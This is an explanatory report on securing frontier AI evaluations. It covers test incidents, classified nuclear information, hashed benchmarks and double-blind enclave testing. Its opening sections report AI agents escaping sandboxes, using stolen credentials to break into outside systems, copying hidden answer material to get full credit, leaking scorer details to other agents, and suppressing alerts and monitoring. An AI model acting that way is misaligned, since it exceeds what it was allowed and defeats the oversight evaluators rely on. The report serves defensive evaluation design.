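News reports have often described all these cases as escapes, but only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to get out.

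| Where the test ran | Was there meant to be internet access? | What went wrong | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Agents used permitted access for actions nobody had authorised | Real GitHub users and outside services |
| Irregular | No | A configuration mistake left the connection open | A real website with the fictional target's name |
| Frontier Security | Only to approved sites | The approved list was too broad | The test's answer key |
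| OpenAI | No direct access | Agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape | Hugging Face's private systems |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A stronger sandbox (an isolated test environment) would not have helped AISI, because its agents never tried to break out of theirs. Irregular could have caught its mistake by checking before each test whether the machine could reach an outside website.

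### What the model can reach

A tested model can read, and may use, anything its environment can reach. Instructions reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only one particular flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. OpenAI found in early experiments that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the system prompt and software that its customers use. But with tens of thousands of agents running, a few may still do so, and a single agent found the credentials that hundreds of others then used.

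Evaluators therefore have to keep secrets such as answer keys and scoring code out of the model's reach, on a separate machine that receives the agent's answer and sends nothing back. Keeping them in another part of the same system is not enough. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. During the ExploitGym runs, agents also left behind small programs that would run when the agents submitted their answers and send information about the scorer to the other agents.

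Agents need some credentials to do their work, but an evaluator can give each run its own, with limited permissions and a short lifetime. OpenAI had given many tests the same Artifactory credential, and in June agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. The evaluator should also wipe the environment between runs. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain control.

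An evaluator with several clients also has to keep their files separate. Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nobody has reported that a model there reached another client's files, but an agent that searches for old transcripts, as OpenAI's did, would probably open them if it could reach them. If one network holds the results for all three developers, testing one developer's model puts the secrets of the other two at risk.

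Evaluators have to weigh all this against realism. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a hacking test that is too restrictive may make a model look harmless when it isn't. AISI had accepted the risk of open access for that reason, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Offering approved software from an internal store is safer, but OpenAI's agents broke through a store of this kind.

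Making a test realistic is a good reason to give the model internet access, but not to leave secrets within its reach. No real attacker gets the answer key, the scoring code or another company's test results, so removing them doesn't make the test less realistic. A realistic network does need passwords for the model to steal, but the evaluator can invent them and make sure they work nowhere else. Only internet access involves a difficult trade-off, and an evaluator could run most tests without it and allow it only for those that depend on it, with someone watching.

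### What evaluators and developers changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and no longer grants it by default in its simulated networks. It is adding finer controls on what agents can connect to, and monitoring that can block actions during a test. In July its general security system detected the unusual traffic only after three days of misbehaviour, though staff then stopped the runs within an hour. AISI is also checking that its tasks can be solved, searching its past tests for similar behaviour and arranging for METR to review the incident. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing a guide to running such tests safely.

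In early August OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how they handle credentials, when they must stop a test and how quickly they report an incident. OpenAI had admitted its own mistakes two weeks earlier, so it had a clear interest in drawing attention to evaluators' mistakes, but these are the right questions to settle in a contract.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where it runs such tests, put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls, and extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. The monitoring also creates a growing store of raw reasoning and security alerts, which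 will need the same protection as any other incident record.

The first known test of the new arrangements had mixed results. According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK summarises it, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. The monitoring system also has to be out of the model's reach. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

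## When does an evaluation involve national-security information?

It is much harder to invent a test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon than to invent passwords for a hacking test. Somebody has to know whether the model's answers about the weapon are right, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

National-security information can enter an evaluation in three ways:

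- Classified inputs: officials use classified material, which only people with a government's permission may see, to write the questions or grade the answers.
- Hazardous collections: each fact is public, but the evaluator gathers facts about a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon from many places and puts them in a useful order.
- Sensitive outputs: nothing classified went into the test, but the model works out something that a government would want to keep secret.

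An evaluator normally knows when it has classified inputs, because a government supplied them. But it can build a hazardous collection without noticing, and it can't know before a test whether the model will produce sensitive output.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data is classified from the moment anyone creates it. Most other American secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. The US Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate,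 John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who communicates or receives Restricted Data can face a fine or prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so.

In the best-known court case, from 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it after interviewing scientists and government employees. The government conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

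Zhang and Henderson think courts might treat a model's answer the same way, even if the model had combined only public sources. If anyone can download a model's weights, the weights might be Restricted Data, because the developer can't filter the answers. With a closed model, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

Under the 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify nuclear information as Restricted Data if it was generated privately, without a government contract. They must do so personally and in writing, and the department must publish a notice. The current rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition, still provide for classifying privately generated information. A private evaluator's transcript may therefore not be Restricted Data until a senior official classifies it. Relying on this would be unwise, because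 the "born secret" doctrine treats such information as classified from the moment it is created, and no court seems to have applied either rule to a model's output.

A private evaluator who asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon can't grade the answer without an expert who knows the classified details, and the rules may forbid that expert to respond. Under a "no comment" policy, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm whether classified information that has become public is accurate. If the answer looks real, the evaluator may not know how to share it lawfully, even with the developer. It is safer to leave detailed nuclear questions to the government, or at least to agree before the test which official will take charge of a worrying transcript.

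### The US nuclear security agency's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and the NNSA extended its tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

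After a year of this testing, the two sides began to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August 2025. The difficulty was that NNSA could not reveal its secrets to Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to show users' conversations to NNSA. As Anthropic describes it, they solved this in four steps:

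1. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that NNSA had supplied, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

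The method works only when officials can turn what they know into a list of warning signs that is less sensitive than the knowledge itself. Anthropic's public account gives the classifier's test results, but not the warning signs or what the year of testing revealed about Claude's nuclear knowledge. Readers can therefore learn something about how well the classifier works, but not how much risk it has to guard against.

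### The American and British institutes

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can join the tests or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce. A single test may bring together the most dangerous version of a model and the people who know most about weapons. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, but did not say how many had used classified material.

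Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI at the same time as the one with CAISI. AISI avoids some of the most dangerous tests by using proxies, which are safer tasks that require similar skills. It acknowledges that experts have to check carefully whether success at the proxy predicts success at the dangerous task. That check may require classified knowledge, but the people who run the test afterwards can work without it.

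### Clearances, separate facilities and export controls

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that someone may see classified material up to a certain level. The person also needs a work-related reason to see each item. According to PolicyRisk, an online reference, access to Restricted Data requires a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret, although a lower clearance is enough for the least sensitive items. It also describes a less sensitive category of nuclear information that is controlled but unclassified and requires no formal clearance.

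These rules shrink the pool of evaluators. Background checks can take months, and foreign citizens usually can't get an American security clearance. An organization where only some staff are cleared also has to keep them from discussing the work with uncleared colleagues.

Classified tests need separate machines too. Typing a classified question into an ordinary API sends it to servers that aren't approved to store it, so the developer has to provide a copy of the model on a classified network, possibly through a cloud company that both sides trust. The transcripts stay on that network, so engineers without clearance can't read the answers they need to fix. Officials have to write them a less sensitive account, as NNSA did with its warning signs.

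Export controls can apply even when nothing is classified. American law restricts the transfer of certain technical information abroad, with separate rules for military items, nuclear technology and goods with both civilian and military uses. Sharing such information with a foreign citizen in the United States can also count as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. An American evaluator may therefore need a licence to show a controlled production method to a foreign colleague in the same office or send it to a partner institute in London. Published information is generally exempt from the rules on dual-use technology, but classified information stays classified even after it is published, so an evaluator has to check export controls and classification rules separately.

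### Why a list of questions can be dangerous

Suppose making a certain weapon takes 40 steps and textbooks explain 35 of them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model adds to the danger will ask about the other five. Anyone who reads the questions learns which steps those are, even without the answers.

Good tests tend to reveal the expert judgement behind them. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck" assessments, which test the abilities that experts consider necessary for making a biological weapon. Reviewers check that the laboratory questions concern the difficult part, and the more closely the questions match the experts' judgement, the more of that judgement they reveal.

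The marking scheme is usually more sensitive than the questions. AISI's rubrics for open-ended questions list what a complete answer has to contain, so a rubric for a weapons question is close to a set of instructions. An evaluator may write it entirely from published papers and still produce something that no single paper contains. The government made this argument in the *Progressive* case, and American rules on nuclear secrets have long provided for classification "by association or compilation". The phrase appears in the contents list of the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

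### Hashmarks: publishing questions without answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to publish a dangerous-knowledge test without its answers. The evaluator publishes each question with a hash of the answer, like the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. Anyone can hash a model's answer and see whether the two match. The test is built as follows:

1. Several experts each write questions with short answers, hash the answers and send them to an auditor.
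2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they feel sure about and return hashes of their answers.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

The auditor never sees a readable answer, so a thief who broke into the auditor's office would find only material that is about to become public. Each hash is computed partly from its question, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes for the whole test.

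Hashed answers are vulnerable to guessing. If a question has 10,000 plausible answers, such as the names of 10,000 chemicals, an attacker can hash them all and look for the match. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash, and gives settings at which one core of an ordinary processor can make about one guess a minute. The table shows how long one core would take to try every answer.

| Plausible answers | At one guess a second | At one guess a minute |
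|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under 2 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 7 days |
| 1 million | 12 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 1,900 years |

An attacker with 100 cores could try 10,000 answers in less than two hours, even if each guess takes a core one minute. Making the hash even slower helps less than it seems to, because it slows honest users by the same factor. The attacker's job is much harder than an honest user's only if there are many plausible answers.

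Language models reduce that number, because an attacker can ask a model to rank the candidates and try the most likely first. If the right answer is among the top 100, the first row of the table applies. The attacker can then use the hash to confirm which guess is correct, which the model could not do alone. Bricman acknowledges this but replies that a model with the answer among its guesses already had part of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make the attack more trouble than other ways of learning the same thing. This defence is reasonable for moderately sensitive facts, but poor for a fact that an attacker could otherwise confirm only through months of laboratory work.

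The answers also have to match character for character, so hashmarks can test whether a model knows a chemical's name, but not whether it can explain why an experiment failed, and that kind of help may matter more to an attacker.

### Hiding the questions as well

Hashing does not protect the questions, and on the most dangerous subjects the questions alone reveal too much. An evaluator could hide the important ones among many irrelevant ones, but a knowledgeable reader might still pick them out, and some questions would be unsafe even when mixed with others.

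The alternative is an escrow arrangement. The evaluator and the developer give the test and the model to a third party they both trust, which runs the test, reports the score and deletes everything. Neither side sees the other's material, and the questions can be open-ended because nobody has to publish them. But the third party briefly holds both a frontier model and a weapons test, which makes it a very attractive target. Moving a very large model onto its machines is also awkward. An inspector could instead run the test inside the developer's data centre and make sure nobody keeps the questions. Trask and colleagues aim to replace much of the trust in such an inspector with encryption and special hardware.

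### Conclusions that the public cannot check

All these arrangements give the public a conclusion but little evidence for it. In the United States, even the conclusions have become scarce. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed CAISI's May announcement from its website within a week. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI was still testing models internally.

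That order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models cross the threshold. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

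The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the government refused to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political pressure on its findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money.

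There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since they might show attackers which methods the NSA takes seriously. The case for hiding the framework is much weaker, because an attacker gains little from knowing who runs a test, how long it lasts or whether a developer can challenge the result. A columnist at Semafor suspects that the government has little to hide because the science is so immature. If the science is that immature, secrecy does more harm, because immature tests contain mistakes, as FrontierMath did, and far fewer people can find them when a test is classified.

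The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, and they could examine the questions without publishing them. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already sponsors several of them. They would probably catch technical errors, but they would be a less convincing check on political pressure.

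### What an evaluator can still publish

Canada's guidance for the AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, with exceptions. Evaluators should always state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. They should withhold hazardous data, attack techniques and test questions that could end up in training data. What they share also depends on the reader. The table applies this guidance to a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, and we used some judgement where the guidance is general.

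| Material | Public | Trusted government bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, model version | In full | In full | In full |
| Questions and marking scheme | How the evaluator made and checked them, with harmless invented examples | In full, if they need them | Only what a repair requires |
| Scores and uncertainty | Overall figures | In full | In full |
| Attacks that worked | A general description | In full, under strict controls | In full |

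The guidance warns evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the details they publish. A separate score for each step in making a weapon, for example, would show which steps the model can help with. An overall score with a margin of error is safer and still informative. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its true rate on similar questions probably lies between 74% and 89%, and readers can take that uncertainty into account without seeing the questions.

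An evaluator can also publish a grade of risk, such as whether the model crossed a threshold the evaluator set in advance. A grade is much less useful to attackers than a transcript, but it still tells them which model might help them most, so it may be wise to wait to publish it until the developer has strengthened the safeguards.

Outsiders can do some checking with even a few published figures. Anthropic reported that its nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could still make no mistakes on a sample of 80. In real use, Anthropic's classifier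 did raise false alarms, including on conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic recognised these as harmless after a further system reviewed groups of flagged conversations together.

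## Can a test run without either side seeing the other's secrets?

NNSA and Anthropic built their nuclear classifier without showing each other classified facts or users' conversations, because they could use a list of warning signs and some artificial prompts instead. An evaluator measuring a model has no such substitute, because the test has to run the real questions on the real model. Whoever controls the machine running the test can normally read both.

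Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Each side has private information (P), which it wants to keep from the other, and required information (R), which it wants from the other for the test. The problem exists when both sides require something that the other wants to keep private:

P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

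Each side has a reason to see some of the other's secrets. An evaluator may want the model's internals, its training data or a version without safeguards. A developer doesn't need to read the test tasks, but it does want assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and storing everything securely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the tasks.

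### Why an API protects only one side

When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's API, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can see every prompt. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but found it unclear whether this applies to evaluations or whether an evaluator could verify it. Evaluators are also in a weak position to ask for more, because most tests are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. A badly written legal requirement could instead give evaluators the stronger position and put the model's security at risk.

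An evaluator may want to hide its methods as well as its tasks. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen knew the test procedure well enough to write software that recognised the official test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and the air pressure. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout. It could submit a well-behaved version and release another. Bucknall and colleagues are making an argument about incentives and don't accuse any AI developer of doing this.

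Hiding how a test works from the developer also limits the help the developer can give. After METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, had audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more if they had known how the audit worked. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of this help in advance, by giving evaluators more access to the model and information about it. The evaluator might then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but it would keep its independence.

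### Who has to trust whom

The ordinary arrangements differ mainly in who has to take the other side's honesty and competence on faith.

| Arrangement | What the developer has to trust | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging contract | The evaluator will protect its login and the model's answers | The developer will not keep or use the tasks |
| Evaluator works on the developer's premises | The evaluator's staff will not misuse what they see | The developer will not copy tasks from its own machines |
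| Weights on the evaluator's machines | The evaluator's honesty and its whole security system | The developer has supplied the right model |
| Trusted third party | The third party will protect the weights | The third party will protect the tasks |

Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic work under the second arrangement. The third arrangement protects the tasks best, but no developer is known to have accepted it for a closed frontier model. A third party could protect both sides, but Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult because the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to agree on an unbiased party.

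A secure enclave is an attempt to replace the third party with a machine that neither side can look inside.

### How a secure enclave works

Someone who rents a computer from a cloud company normally has to trust the company not to read what their program holds in memory, and not to run a different program and send back false results. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both.

The processor encrypts everything an enclave puts in memory, so an employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The processor creates a temporary key for this when the enclave starts. The key stays inside the hardware and disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

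Encryption is no help if the program inside the enclave sends the secrets out itself, so the customer also needs to know exactly which program is running. Attestation provides this information. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues describe a check that works roughly as follows:

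1. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over to it. These hashes are called measurements, and any change to the software changes them.
2. The customer sends the enclave a random number, which the reply has to include. This stops the operator from sending an old reply.
3. The enclave returns a report containing the measurements and the random number, signed with the chip's key. The report also contains a new encryption key, so that the customer's data can reach only this enclave.
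4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the data. Otherwise, the customer sends nothing.

The fourth step requires a way to connect a measurement to readable source code. Programmers can make this connection with a reproducible build, in which anyone who builds the software from the same public source gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. A single honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. Without a reproducible build, the customer knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

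A customer who uses an enclave still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, because the lowest layers of software inside the processor are closed. These layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't change them to attack one victim. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

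Two parties can also share an enclave. In a standard example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Both check the attestation report before they enter their balances. In a double-blind evaluation, a model and a set of test tasks replace the two balances.

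### The double-blind protocol

The millionaires can both read the whole program. A developer and an evaluator often can't, because the code that runs the model may contain trade secrets and the code that marks the answers may reveal the evaluator's methods. Trask and colleagues deal with this in a protocol of seven steps, using OpenMined's program PySyft:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the tasks and the marking code.
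2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the tasks to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material and its code, with the secret parts of the code hidden.
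6. Each reviews what it can see of the other's code, together with proof that the hidden parts use only approved operations. The enclave runs nothing until both have agreed.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose, or to both.

The sixth step is the main advance on OpenMined's project with EleutherAI, in which the data's owner had to read the evaluator's query before running it. It works because even secret code consists of ordinary operations. A developer's arrangement of thousands of multiplications and additions may be valuable, but the operations themselves aren't secret, so the two sides can agree on a list of operations that can't open a network connection or write data anywhere it could escape from. Software then checks that the hidden code uses only those operations. The evaluator learns that the code can't send the tasks out, but not how the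 model works.

Marking code limited to a list of safe operations could still use ordinary arithmetic to hide the developer's secrets in the result, which the enclave is supposed to release. RAND's warning about programs that return the weights a little at a time applies here too. A single percentage can carry almost no hidden information, but a thousand answers of 2,000 characters each come to about 2 megabytes, enough to hold a long system prompt 100 times over. Trask and colleagues specify that the evaluator's approved operations must not leak the developer's intellectual property, but this is hard to guarantee one operation at a time, so it is safer for the two sides to limit the size and form of the result as well.

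Encryption hides the contents of an upload but not its size. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor that promotes a similar system as a "verifiable clean room", points out that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. Whoever hosts the enclave may be able to estimate that size from the amount of incoming data, unless the developer adds padding.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined tried an early version of this with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an Nvidia H100 processor.

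None of this material needed protection, and the evaluation code revealed the model's full architecture. The trial rehearsed how two organisations might agree on a shared computation. Writing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of that time, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

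### The Gemini pilot

The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and Trask and colleagues' technical report gives the details. Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights Google has not published.

AVERI, an American institute that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither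 evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, private weights |
| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Evaluators | AISI | AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
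| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Nvidia and Microsoft | Google |

The pilot is good evidence that lawyers, security staff and engineers at several organisations can agree to such a test and carry it out. It provides very little information about the model. Trask and colleagues don't report the scores or the number of prompts. They also don't compare the results with those from AILuminate's public prompts, which might have shown whether secrecy made a difference.

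Trask and colleagues also did not report measuring how much the enclave slowed processing. They put the overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 post by Nvidia, which makes the processor. The 2024 account used a similar figure. This estimate may well be right for a single processor, but a frontier model needs many. The pilot ran on one H100, while the earlier example model, with 1.05 trillion parameters, would need at least 27 just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name large groups of linked enclaves as their next goal. The 2024 account warns that the timing of messages between processors in such a group could reveal information about the model.

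Flash Lite is also a lightweight model from a 2025 family, so having it stolen would have hurt Google much less than having its best current model stolen. The pilot doesn't show that Google, or any other developer, would trust an enclave with its best model.

### How strong are the guarantees?

Trask and colleagues write that their method provides "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer does not receive the evaluator's prompts, but their list of limitations shows that the pilot fell short of this in three ways.

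First, nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. Gemini's software uses Google's own operations as well as ones from public libraries, and the team decided that replacing Google's would take too much engineering work. The list of approved operations was therefore incomplete. This gap is serious because, as Trask and colleagues themselves explain, unknown code in an enclave might copy a user's data and send it out. AVERI knew about the gap and accepted it.

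Second, outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can make an identical copy to confirm that the system was built from the published source.

Third, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm that Google's cloud was running the right software.

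These limits matter more because Google supplied both the cloud and the model in the pilot, whereas the usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company has little reason to want the customer's data. Code that nobody had inspected might have leaked the prompts without any help from the chip manufacturer.

There is no sign that Google did this, and the pilot still protected the prompts better than an API would have. Prompts sent through an API could end up in training data through ordinary logging or careless copying. For them to leak from the pilot, Google would have had to build a way out on purpose or leave a serious flaw in its code. The evaluators were therefore well protected against accidents, but less so against deliberate cheating.

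It is hard to say how much better this protects secrets than rules and contracts that people follow. Isaac and colleagues write that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential, while OpenMined argues that the risk of exposure has led some people to doubt test results altogether. Google has its past practice to defend, and OpenMined makes the software and lists Google among its early supporters. Neither gives figures on how often prompts have leaked.

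A second pilot could fairly easily fix some of the weaknesses by using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, and having an independent organisation verify the attestation. Inspecting the code that runs a large commercial model will be harder, because the developer has to rewrite it or let a trusted outsider read it. Trask and colleagues report that agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They hope that a simple sign of security, like the padlock in a web browser, will eventually replace most of this work.

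Bucknall and colleagues worry that a developer could submit one model for testing and release another. Even perfect attestation wouldn't rule this out, because the evaluator can't see the weights and so can't tell whether they are the ones customers will use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A hash of the weights could work, but outsiders could check it against the released model only if the developer also ran its public service in an enclave.

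### Attacks on the enclave itself

All of this assumes the chip works as its manufacturer intended. Security researchers have broken into earlier enclaves, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention three kinds of attack. Some read leftover data from the processor's internal storage. Others disturb the chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can exploit. Side-channel attacks work out a secret from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes.

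Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues argue that these discoveries made enclaves more mature and increased public trust in them. That is reasonable for the older processor enclaves, which researchers had been attacking for years. But AI models depend on graphics processors, whose enclaves were still in public testing in 2024. Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks as the way someone with access to a developer's computing infrastructure might steal a model, and rate that risk as medium.

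Whoever runs the data centre has the best opportunity for such attacks, which is another reason to keep the enclave off the developer's cloud. Customers can also refuse to send data to a chip whose internal software is out of date, which protects them against flaws the manufacturer has fixed but not against unknown ones. If the secret numbers in a chip leaked, an attacker could sign a convincing report for an enclave that didn't exist. Short tests limit the damage, because the enclave holds the secrets only while it is running.

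### RUSI's controls

An enclave protects material for a few hours, but evaluators may have access for weeks and keep their files for years. Hurel and colleagues describe a wider range of measures for this longer period, divided into technical controls, procedures and contract terms. The table lists the main ones.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves for access to weights; watermarked outputs; systems that block exports | Session logs and reviews; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
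| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments for design details; interfaces limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses; ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in a sandbox; restricted access to safety training | Time limits on attacks; coordinated disclosure | Agreement on responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Different access for different clearances or tests | Vetting of evaluators; controlled disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline, in hours, for reporting dual-use abilities; safe harbour |
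| Accidental exposure | Enclaves; tools that detect data leaving | Security training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys; minimum permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular checks; a checklist for ending access | Fixed end date; search for dormant accounts |

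Surprisingly, the list has no row for model manipulation, one of RUSI's seven risks, even though Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Fine-tuning in a sandbox, which they list under jailbreaks, would help. A developer should also delete the altered model after the test, or at least make sure it can never replace the original.

Two of the procedures, reviewing session logs and query patterns, may help a developer catch a thief, but they also reveal the test tasks, which evaluators want to keep private. RUSI's list favours the developer in this mutual privacy problem, as none of the technical controls is meant to keep the evaluator's tasks from the developer. An evaluator that adopts the list should add its own terms, such as a ban on reading or reusing its tasks and a limit on how long the developer may keep any logs. If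 the test runs in an enclave, the developer can approve the code in advance instead of watching the prompts.

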